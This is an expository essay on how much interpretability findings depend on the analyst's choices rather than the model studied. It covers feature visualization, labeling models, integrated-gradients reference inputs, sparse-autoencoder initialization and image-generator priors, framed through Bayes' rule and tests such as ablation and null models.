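# How much of an interpretability finding comes from the analyst's prior rather than the model

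## What a finding owes to the model and what it owes to the analyst

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its *activations* for that input, and researchers try to work out what they represent. They report, for instance, that one unit of an image classifier responds to curves, or that a language model's activations encode the location of a place named in the text.

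An interpretability finding depends on both the network under study, called the *target model*, and the *analyst's prior*, which is everything that shapes the finding before anyone examines the target model. The prior can include a starting image, a penalty that keeps results tidy, a collection of examples, another AI model that writes the labels, or a fixed idea of what an explanation looks like. If most of a finding comes from the prior, the researcher has learned little about the target model, however sensible the finding sounds.

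### A unit that looks like a dog detector

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, examines unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. The method, also called feature visualization, creates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. It starts from random noise, calculates how changes to the pixels would affect the activation, and adjusts the image step by step to increase it. For unit 143, the result resembled the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curved downward. A researcher who looked only at this image would label the unit "dogs".

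The article then optimized several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. They still shared mostly the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

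The label changed from "dogs" to "fur" because the analyst asked for several images instead of one, while GoogLeNet stayed the same. "Dogs" would still have been a plausible label. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that another unit of the same network does detect dog heads, in any pose. They also remarked that people who argue over such cases lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with the object.

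Large networks have far too many parts for people to inspect in this way, so researchers have automated much of the work. They look for units of meaning called *features*. A feature can be a single neuron or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things (one in GoogLeNet responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars), so many researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few active entries of a learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry then counts as a feature. With a *probe*, the researcher instead picks a property in advance and trains a simple classifier to read it from the activations. To describe a feature in words, researchers often use a *labeling model*, a language model that writes a description from examples that activate the feature.

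Each of these tools brings its own choices. The labeling method of *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) takes the target network, a set of images to show it, and a list of concepts from which the label must come. If the list contains "dog" but not "fur", the label for unit 143 cannot be "fur", whatever the network does. Instructions to the labeling model also restrict the label. *LINE* (2026) asks for exactly one concept of one to three words and prefers a specific label to a broad one, which makes a label like "dog fur, and anything that looks like it" unlikely. Labels remain ambiguous even when the wording is free. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared descriptions of a single vision neuron. The language model Gemma's description emphasized the rough texture and knots of tree branches, while some human participants wrote only that the neuron detects branches, and another mentioned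 bark.

### The same problem in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to keep the two contributions apart. For two rival labels it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how much the analysis favors one label over another before it uses any data from the target model. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed activations would be under each label. In *Phantom Evidence*, a paper about convincing but empty results in science, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that all the evidential value of an observation lies in the likelihood ratio. When that ratio equals 1, the observation leaves the prior odds unchanged, however persuasive the output looks.

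In an invented case, a labeling model's prior odds are 20 to 1 for "dogs" over "fur texture", perhaps because the captions in its training data name objects much more often than textures. The photographs that activate the feature favor "fur texture" by 3 to 1. The posterior odds for "dogs" are then 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7 to 1, a probability of 0.87.

| Analysis | Prior odds, dogs to fur | Likelihood ratio, dogs to fur | Probability of "dogs" |
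|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.87 |
| Without the model's evidence | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.95 |
| With even prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

The evidence favored fur, but the analysis still returned "dogs" with a confidence that most readers would accept. Three independent observations of the same strength would favor fur by 27 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior. But photographs picked from one collection by one rule usually aren't independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about galleries of successful outputs, where additional examples stop adding evidence if they all share a shortcut.

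Real labeling models don't come with a stated lean of 20 to 1, but researchers can estimate their lean. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) separately models how probable a description is in general and how probable it is given the images that activate a neuron, then picks the description whose probability the images raise most.

The analyst also influences the formula's likelihood ratio by deciding which evidence to collect. With unit 143, the extra images supplied observations that a single image could not, without changing anyone's lean toward dogs. The analyst's prior therefore includes more than the prior odds in the formula, and a test of its influence has to vary the choice of evidence as well as the labeling model's preferences.

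In the wider sense, a conclusion is *prior-driven* to the extent that it survives replacing the model, and *model-driven* to the extent that it survives replacing the prior. In the invented case, the label "dogs" is strongly prior-driven because it persists without any evidence, and hardly model-driven because its probability falls to 0.25 under even prior odds. The two properties are not shares of a fixed total, so a conclusion can also have neither or both. A label that depends on which examples came up in a random draw may survive neither replacement. A label may survive both if the original and replacement setups have something in common, such as a photo collection full of dogs.

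### Three tests

Two of the tests that follow from these definitions are already in the table. *Signal ablation* removes or restricts the information that reaches the analysis from the target model, as in the second row. If the labeling model still answers "dogs" without the photographs, the photographs did not produce that answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on verbalizers, language models that receive activations directly and describe them in text. A model with only the input text did about as well.

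Ablation cannot show that the removed signal was evidence against the answer. Suppose the evidence had favored dogs by 3 to 1 instead. The full analysis would give "dogs" a probability of 0.98, and ablation would lower it to 0.95. That difference is easy to overlook, even though the model's evidence was real and correct. If the answer changes under ablation, the analysis evidently uses the signal, but its interpretation of the signal may still be wrong.

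A *null model* is a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. The test runs the same analysis on it. This differs from ablation because the analysis still receives activations and goes through every step, including the selection of the most striking examples, and those steps can produce a pattern by themselves. For example, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on randomized language models often had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

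A null model estimates the probability of a convincing result when there is nothing to find, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Kamitani and Shirakawa show why this matters with images that AI systems reconstruct from brain activity. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time, looking realistic multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, success multiplies those odds by 90.

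The explanations a null model can rule out depend on which properties of the trained model it lacks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical inference in the field, notes that different nulls test different hypotheses and asks researchers to report which one they used. If unit 143 detected fur rather than dogs, the trained network would differ just as clearly from a random one. Beating the null therefore shows that training put something there, but leaves open whether "dogs" is the right label.

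In the third row of the table, the prior changes while the target model and its evidence stay fixed. The new prior, called a *counterfactual prior*, can be another labeling model, list of concepts, or starting point. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* first trained a verbalizer on deliberately implausible descriptions. Its explanations stayed mostly implausible, although they allowed nearly as accurate a reconstruction of the activations.

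If a conclusion changes when the prior changes, the evidence was too weak to settle the question, but the test can't show which prior was better. A prior of even odds is not more likely to be right by default. A conclusion that holds is robust only to the priors that were tried. Two labeling models that learned from similar captions may both favor object names, and swapping one for the other would then test very little.

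### Why the prior cannot simply go

Feature visualization shows what an analysis produces without a prior. When researchers optimize an image with no constraint, they get noise and high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the unit but resemble none of the network's usual inputs. *Feature Visualization* concludes that useful images require some prior, regularizer or constraint. It also warns that with the strongest kind, a learned model of natural images, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

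A more general reason is what philosophers call underdetermination, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses. Several incompatible explanations can fit all the available evidence, and then only added assumptions can decide between them. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Silencing either node alone leaves the output equal to the input, so "A carries the signal", "B carries the signal" and "both do" explain the behavior equally well.

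A preference for simple explanations discards "both" and leaves A and B tied. The researcher can settle the question by forcing each node to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, which only "both" predicts, so the preference for simplicity ruled out the one explanation that fits the evidence. In a network of realistic size, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates, so the researcher still needs some preference among explanations.

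A flat prior is still a prior, because it depends on which hypotheses someone chose to list. If the list contains only "dogs" and "fur", "dogs" starts with a probability of one half, but adding "wool" and "carpet" lowers that to one quarter.

A prior-driven conclusion may also be true. If 20 out of 21 such features really were dog detectors, a labeling model that answered "dogs" regardless of the evidence would be right 95% of the time. Li and colleagues describe a similar situation with verbalizers, which can answer correctly from their own knowledge when the target model happens to know the same things. But such an answer gives no information about the particular feature, and it will be wrong when the feature is unusual, which is when interpretability researchers most need a correct answer.

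### How much, compared with what

In the invented case, the title question can't be answered with a percentage, because the evidence counts against the conclusion. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add, the prior contributes 1.30 in favor of "dogs" and the evidence contributes −0.48. The total is 0.82, which is less than the prior contributed alone.

The split between model and prior also depends on the rival explanation. Suppose the same photographs favor dogs over cars by 1,000 to 1. The label "dogs" is then model-driven when the alternative is cars, since almost any reasonable prior would lead to it, but prior-driven when the alternative is fur. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept the same restriction for their measure of overestimated evidence, which a researcher can report only as a difference from a stated baseline. This dependence does not make the answer arbitrary. *The Dead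 Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error.

Measurements on real pipelines can also depend on the analyst's choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined scores for SAE features in Pythia-160M, a small language model. One language model described each feature, another used the description to predict the feature's activations, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. The paper then calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features. The share was 0.86 when only the wording of the descriptions changed, 0.57 when the model that wrote them changed, and 0.03 when the collection of text changed. Some of that last drop may be legitimate,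 since a feature can be specific to one kind of text. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, where that explanation is hard to defend because both are collections of general web text.

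## Starting points: first images, reference inputs and first dictionaries

Many interpretability methods start with an image or a dictionary, repeatedly make small changes that improve a score, and stop when no small change improves it further. The analyst chooses the starting point, and that choice can determine the result.

For example, the function −(x² − 1)² has two peaks of equal height, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a dip between them at 0. A search that always moves uphill ends at 1 if it starts at 0.1, and at −1 if it starts at −0.1. An analyst who always started at 0.1 would find the peak at 1 every time and miss the other, though both are real. If the search stopped early, its answer would stay close to 0.1, where there is no peak.

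Searches inside neural networks usually have many local solutions. The starting point can lead the search to just one of several solutions that the target model really has, which makes the finding incomplete. It can also leave its own content in the result, which makes the finding wrong. Repeating the search from a different starting point, a form of counterfactual prior, can reveal either effect.

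### An image that starts from the feature's own effects

Feature visualization on image classifiers can start from random noise. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) extended the method to an image generator in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, they found that starting from noise did not work. Their target model was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a *latent diffusion model*, which turns noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each of many time-steps. It works on a compressed form of the picture, the *latent*, which a decoder then converts into pixels. The features came from an SAE that other researchers had trained on one of the model's layers.

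The method, *latent visualization by optimization*, has four steps:

1. Find out when the feature is active, since it may respond to different things early and late in the process. The researchers ran the model on its training images, counted how often the feature ranked among the 20 most active at each time-step, and kept up to three peaks.
2. Make a starting image by *steering*. While the model generates a picture, the researchers add the feature's direction to the layer's activations, at the time-steps where the feature is normally active. The amount added is a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the training data. For SAE features they settled on a multiple of 500.
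3. Optimize. Beginning with the latent of the steered image, 100 small steps change the latent so that the feature activates more strongly at the chosen time-step. Regularizers, penalties and filters that discourage noise and extreme values, act during this step.
4. Decode the latent into an image, and compare it with training images that activate the feature and with the steered images.

A starting image made by steering carries information about the target model, but it shows what the feature does to the model's output. The finished visualization should show what activates the feature. If part of the starting image remains in the final image, an analyst can mistake an effect of the feature for its cause.

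The starting image can persist through optimization, as feature 10331 shows. At two of its three activity peaks, the optimized images depicted a human figure, and the activation reached 3.4 and 6.7. At the third, they were plain and resembled the steered start, and the activation reached only 1.8. This failure was easy to spot because the start was plain, but it would be harder to spot for feature 27. Steering that feature at twice the strength eventually chosen produced a clear picture of flowers without optimization, and optimizing from a steered start gave faded floral compositions. Flowers may well activate feature 27, but the images can't establish this because the flowers could already have been in the start.

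Feature 9984 is evidence against copying from the starting image. Its optimized images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, but its steered images had no consistent diagonal, so the optimization must have added the strokes. The feature's activation reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Training images that activate it also share a diagonal layout, although their subjects differ. Something else in the procedure might still explain the strokes, since the tuning notes also describe diagonal strokes for feature 15 and diagonal cables for feature 14.

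Szokalski and Modrzejewski call the steered start essential. They compared it with random noise on six SAE features and six single channels of the layer, and every run that started from random noise collapsed into noise. But they ran this comparison before tuning the regularizers, which mainly serve to suppress that kind of noise. A noise start might do better with the final settings.

They also chose the settings by eye, because the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is. They varied one group of settings at a time and kept a new value when the pictures looked better. After the first comparisons, they kept only the features whose steered images looked most promising. One setting controls whether the latent receives the amount of noise the model expects at that time-step. Neither option was consistently better, so they ran both and showed the better result for each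 feature. These choices all favor recognizable pictures, so the published images show the method at its best.

The missing control is a run that optimizes one feature from another feature's steered image. For example, a researcher could optimize the human-figure feature from a start steered toward feature 10204, which the paper associates with roses. A human figure in the result would not depend on the start, whereas roses would have come from it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski used five random seeds per feature, but all five starts were steered toward that same feature, so agreement between seeds can't show whether the content depends on the start. Comparing features did expose one artifact during tuning, a house-like shape in one channel's weakly steered image that also appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed.

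### The reference input in integrated gradients

A starting point can also matter where there is no search. Attribution methods divide the credit for one output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, which begins at a reference input x′ that stands for missing information and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The credit for input i is:

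IGᵢ(x; x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The derivative, or gradient, measures how fast the output changes with input i. The integral averages this gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the change in input i from the reference to its actual value.

The average is needed because the gradient at the actual input can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a method that used only that gradient would give the input little credit. Integrated gradients gives it the full 0.993. In general, its credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. The same construction, applied to a network's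 internal neurons, is called *conductance*, so the choice of reference also affects claims about those neurons.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, the function f = x₁ · x₂ has an output of 1 at the point (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), the path is (α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which averages 0.5 along this path. Since x₁ changes by 1, its credit is 0.5, and by symmetry so is the credit for x₂. From the reference (0, 1), x₂ equals 1 all along the path, so the gradient for x₁ is always 1 and x₁ receives a credit of 1. Since x₂ does not change, it receives 0.

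| Reference | Output at the reference | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three results satisfy completeness, and all three references give an output of zero, so neither property can be used to choose between them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that a reference with an output of zero, at least approximately, is possible for most deep networks. The function treats its two inputs identically, so a claim that x₁ matters more than x₂ would come entirely from the reference. But it is true of the function that x₁ accounts for the whole change when x₂ was already present.

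The usual reference for images is a black image. A black pixel does not differ from this reference, so it gets zero credit even when it belongs to the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in Distill, shows this with the image classifier Inception V4, where the black parts of a killer whale received no emphasis. The article also imagines a patient whose blood sugar is 0. If the reference were also 0, the method would give blood sugar no credit for a prediction of high risk, although such a level would be fatal.

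The alternatives it examines have their own drawbacks. The image farthest from the original in color avoids the zero distances, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy favors fine detail, because smooth regions barely change when blurred. If the reference is random noise, some pixels match it by chance. Averaging over many references removes the effect of these chance matches but requires a distribution to draw the references from. In the product example, an even mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives credits of 0.5 and 0.5, while a nine-to-one mixture gives 0.9 and 0.1.

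*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet images with the classifier ResNet-18. It scored integrated gradients and two variants that follow other paths, and higher scores are better:

| Method | Black reference | Average color | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided variant | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
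| Spectral variant | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients' score nearly doubled when the reference changed from black to blurred. The ranking of the methods also changed, and the guided variant ranked above the spectral one only when the reference was the average color.

Many of the scores that could be used to choose a reference depend on a reference themselves. They replace the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how the output changes, and the replacement is a kind of reference. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on the classifier ResNet-50 and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even in a linear model. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's value times its weight, which favors integrated gradients and similar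 methods. If noise is added instead, the change is the noise times the weight, whatever the input's value, so methods that rank by gradient alone do best.

Several researchers have looked for a reference that needs no such benchmark to justify it. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) defend the all-zero input. They argue that people describe an image by its pixel values, which are already measured from zero, just as a car's speed is measured relative to the road. That argument explains what the numbers mean, but not what the network treats as missing. Cui and Fan note that DETR, an object detector, still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image. Picard and colleagues similarly found that, for most of the common replacements, their classifier confidently predicted a class when the whole image consisted of that replacement.

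Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, instead define missing information by the output. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method gradually changes the actual image to move the prediction toward this even split, adding up the gradients along the way. This removes the need to pick a reference color but brings back the search for a reference image. Many images could leave a classifier undecided, and the one the method reaches depends on the original image, the step sizes and two smoothness terms. The even split is also a choice, and Martino and Tschiatschek mention that a tie between two selected classes could serve as the reference for a more specific comparison.

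Picard and colleagues also let the target model determine the reference. They wanted a reference that removes information without producing images unlike those the model normally sees, and none of the existing references they tested did both. They therefore used feature visualization to create an image that produces zero activations in the network's second-to-last layer. This image balanced the two goals better, but any image made this way depends on the starting points and regularizers used in feature visualization.

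Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference isn't a failure as long as the researcher states the reference, because changing the reference changes the question being answered. The product example supports them. But stating a reference doesn't make it the relevant one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that in weather and climate models, the neutral state could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast. Each is a sensible comparison, and a reader can't tell from the resulting map of credits alone which one the researcher used.

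### Dictionaries that begin in the same place

An SAE's dictionary usually starts as random numbers, which training gradually adjusts. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts learn partly different features, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that longer training does not remove the instability. If a feature reappears in every run, researchers often take that as a sign that it belongs to the target model.

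Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Archetypal SAE*. An ordinary SAE lets a dictionary entry point in any direction, while an *archetypal SAE* requires every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Because a dataset contains far too many activations to average over, the researchers grouped them into 32,000 clusters with k-means and used the cluster centers in place of the individual activations. A relaxed version lets each entry deviate slightly from its average.

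To measure stability, Fel and colleagues matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 when two entries point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.927 and a standard SAE scored 0.542, though both reconstructed the activations about equally well. They attributed the higher stability to the geometric constraint.

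Their published pseudocode suggests another explanation. The dictionary is D = WC + Λ, where C holds the cluster centers, W the weights and Λ the small deviations. Training begins with W as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so each dictionary entry starts exactly on one cluster center. The centers are the same in every run, so two archetypal SAEs begin with identical dictionaries, unlike ordinary SAEs, which begin with unrelated ones.

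Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the first dictionary. They gave an ordinary SAE, without the constraint, the same cluster centers as its first dictionary, and they also removed the constraint from an archetypal SAE. The two procedures amount to the same model and gave identical results, so they count as one result. The distance in the table is 1 minus the cosine similarity after matching, so lower values mean that two runs agree more. R² measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

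| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, cluster-center start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement between runs than the full archetypal method. Adding the constraint to the shared start made the runs less alike and the reconstruction worse in both the vision model and the language model.

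In another experiment, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on 50 million tokens of text and tracked the distance between each dictionary entry and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary. For archetypal SAEs with the usual start, the distance stayed at about zero. When they started from different random weights, the distance began at about 0.88 and fell to 0.35. Ordinary SAEs with random starts reached 0.17. The randomly started archetypal SAEs moved toward each other, so the data had some influence on where they ended up, but they converged more slowly than SAEs without the archetypal constraint.

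Brzozowski and Chung call agreement between the final dictionaries *stability* and convergence from different starting points *stabilization*. Only stabilization is evidence that the activations determine the dictionary. A team that needs the same dictionary every time can fix the starting point, but agreement between its runs is then not evidence that the features are real.

Brzozowski and Chung raise another problem with the measure. Activations often share a large average component, which makes all the cluster centers point in roughly the same direction. The average similarity between centers was 0.298 in DINOv2 and 0.362 in Pythia-160M, and it dropped to about zero once they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would have solved this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung subtract the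 mean in their own comparisons, so the result in the table does not depend on this problem.

The ablation is small. The vision test used one image class, rabbits, and the language test used one layer of one model. Brzozowski and Chung took their settings from the original code without trying others, and acknowledge that longer training could change the order. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

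The dispute concerns only stability. Fel and colleagues also built images from known objects and tested whether single dictionary entries could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached an accuracy of 0.945, compared with 0.814 for the standard SAE. K-means scored 0.768, so the cluster centers alone don't explain the gain. But the comparison did not include a standard SAE trained from those centers, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point.

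## Regularizers and image generators in feature visualization

In feature visualization, the starting image is used once, but a regularizer or image generator affects every step of the search. Without one, the search ends in noise, so whatever keeps the image recognizable also helps determine what it shows. Researchers first used simple penalties, and later used generators trained on large collections of photographs. The images became much easier to recognize, but it is less clear whether they became better evidence about the target model.

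### Penalties as hidden priors

The basic method of feature visualization is also called *activation maximization*. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, survey the many versions that subtract a penalty:

x* = the image x that maximizes s(x) − λR(x)

Here s(x) is the feature's activation for image x, R(x) is the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so favors smooth images. Other methods penalize extreme pixel values, blur the image slightly after each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns robust to these changes remain.

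These regularizers mainly correct small-scale noise. Images for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, still showed pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. The network may have learned only the pepper's shiny skin, or changes to single pixels may rarely add up to a whole object. Some researchers then favored changes near the center of the image, or started from an average of training photographs. Their images were somewhat more coherent, but those two choices themselves encourage a single centered pepper.

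Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a penalty acts as a prior. The image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)), where the second factor acts as the prior. For example, penalizing squared pixel values amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around their average, while using no penalty treats all images, including noise, as equally likely.

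The same idea can describe a whole range of images instead of a single best one:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

The image prior p(x) is the probability of each image without regard to the feature. The guidance strength β sets how much the feature's activation counts, and the analyst samples images to inspect from the distribution q(x).

A one-dimensional example shows how the two factors trade off. Let the "image" be a single number x, let the prior be a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, and let the activation be s(x) = −(x − 5)²/2, which is highest at x = 5. The product of the two factors is also a bell curve, with mean (μ + 5β)/(1 + β).

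| Guidance β | Weight on the prior's center | Mean, prior centered at 0 | Mean, prior centered at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Most of the distance between the two priors remains in the results when guidance is weak. Strong guidance makes the results nearly agree, although both still fall short of 5. Guidance has less effect on a narrower prior. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, guidance of 4 gives means of only 2.5 and 3.5. If a prior assigns some images a probability of zero, no amount of guidance will produce them.

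An analyst cannot tell from the activation alone how far the prior has moved the result. With β = 1, a prior centered at 0 gives a mean of 2.5, and one centered at 10 gives 7.5. Both means are 2.5 from the peak, so the average activation is the same. An analyst who checked only that the images activated the feature would accept either set.

### Generators that learned from photographs

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-made penalties with a deep generator network. The generator turns a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. It had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from their activations in one layer of CaffeNet. To visualize a unit, the researchers kept the generator and the target model fixed and changed only the code, so the search could reach only images the generator could produce.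 They also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce.

The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones. But the researchers had picked the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. A recognizable image was therefore not evidence that the search had found what the unit responds to most.

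They also tested whether the images reflected what activates the units or what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and reassembling them in random order for the first classifier, swapping the color channels for the second, and blurring for the third. They then visualized all the output units with the same generator. Units for ordinary classes often gave coherent, naturally colored, sharp images, while units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colors or washed-out detail, depending on the alteration.

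This experiment changes the target model and keeps the prior fixed, so it is good evidence that layout, color and sharpness did not come from the generator alone. It also shows that a generator trained on natural photographs can produce unnatural images. But the alterations were large and the researchers knew what to look for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the generator would reveal a subtle preference that nobody expected.

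The researchers also checked units whose images showed patches of texture or off-center objects. Only 2% of the training photographs for "school bus" showed the whole object in a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp". The researchers then moved the standard views from five classes like "school bus" into separate classes and trained a new classifier. The units for these new classes produced images of whole objects, so the textures and off-center objects in the earlier images had evidently reflected the training data.

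Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that the generator transferred unevenly to other networks. The images were best for CaffeNet, the network from which the generator had learned, worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for ResNet, a deeper network. An analyst comparing the three sets of images could mistake the generator's poorer fit to ResNet for evidence that ResNet's units represent less definite things. The researchers also considered that greater depth might make the search harder, and they called finding a prior that works equally well for all architectures an open challenge. In a survey three years later, Nguyen and colleagues gave the same general warning about powerful image priors as the Distill article *Feature Visualization*.

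### The KL-minimal account

Zhou and colleagues give the most developed recent argument for a strong prior. They want images that activate the feature but stay close to natural images so that people can understand them. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of visualizations, q, and the distribution of natural images, p. This divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images x drawn from q, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they pick the one with the smallest divergence from p.

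The distribution that diverges least from p while having the required average activation is the one given earlier, q_β(x) ∝ p(x)exp(βs(x)), with β chosen to produce that average. For any distribution q, its divergence from p minus β times its average activation equals its divergence from q_β minus a constant, so both are smallest when q equals q_β.

From this position they criticize three older approaches. Activation maximization returns the single most probable image, which in high dimensions can be very atypical. For example, if an image is pure noise, with 10,000 pixel values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most probable image has every pixel at zero, but almost every image drawn lies at a distance of about 100 from it. They also object that regularizers bias the image, as when total variation makes it too smooth.

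They also criticize the common practice of showing the photographs in a collection that activate a feature most. A cutoff on the activation selects many examples that barely pass it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace the examples and change what the feature seems to mean. In a two-dimensional simulation where both approaches had the same average activation, the distribution with a cutoff was 0.62 from the prior on a scale from 0 to 1, and theirs was 0.51 from it.

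Some methods search for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that activate a feature. They can find only pictures that a prompt can describe. On one feature, DEXTER, which searches for actual words, reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

The case against prompts rests on a measured failure. The simulation is weaker evidence because, if "interpretable" is defined as "close to p", the formula that minimizes the divergence from p must score best. The complaint about regularizers also applies to p. Zhou and colleagues concede in their limitations that a natural-image prior may favor plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model.

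*EnergyDPS* puts the account into practice, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the prior. At each step from noise to picture, it estimates the finished picture, calculates how to increase the feature's activation for that estimate, and moves the picture slightly in that direction. The target was the vision model DINOv3, and the features came from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE.

The researchers compared their method with MACO, which optimizes an image directly, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt. They used 100 randomly chosen features and tuned all methods to similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM score image quality automatically. People rated from 1 to 4 how clearly four images made for one feature shared a concept.

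| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

All four human raters and both AI raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average rating, although for one person its lead over MACO was only 2.90 to 2.77. The raters' written descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. These results show that its images are clearer, but not that they are more faithful to the features, because the researchers had deliberately made the activations similar and every other measure concerned how the images looked or how people interpreted them.

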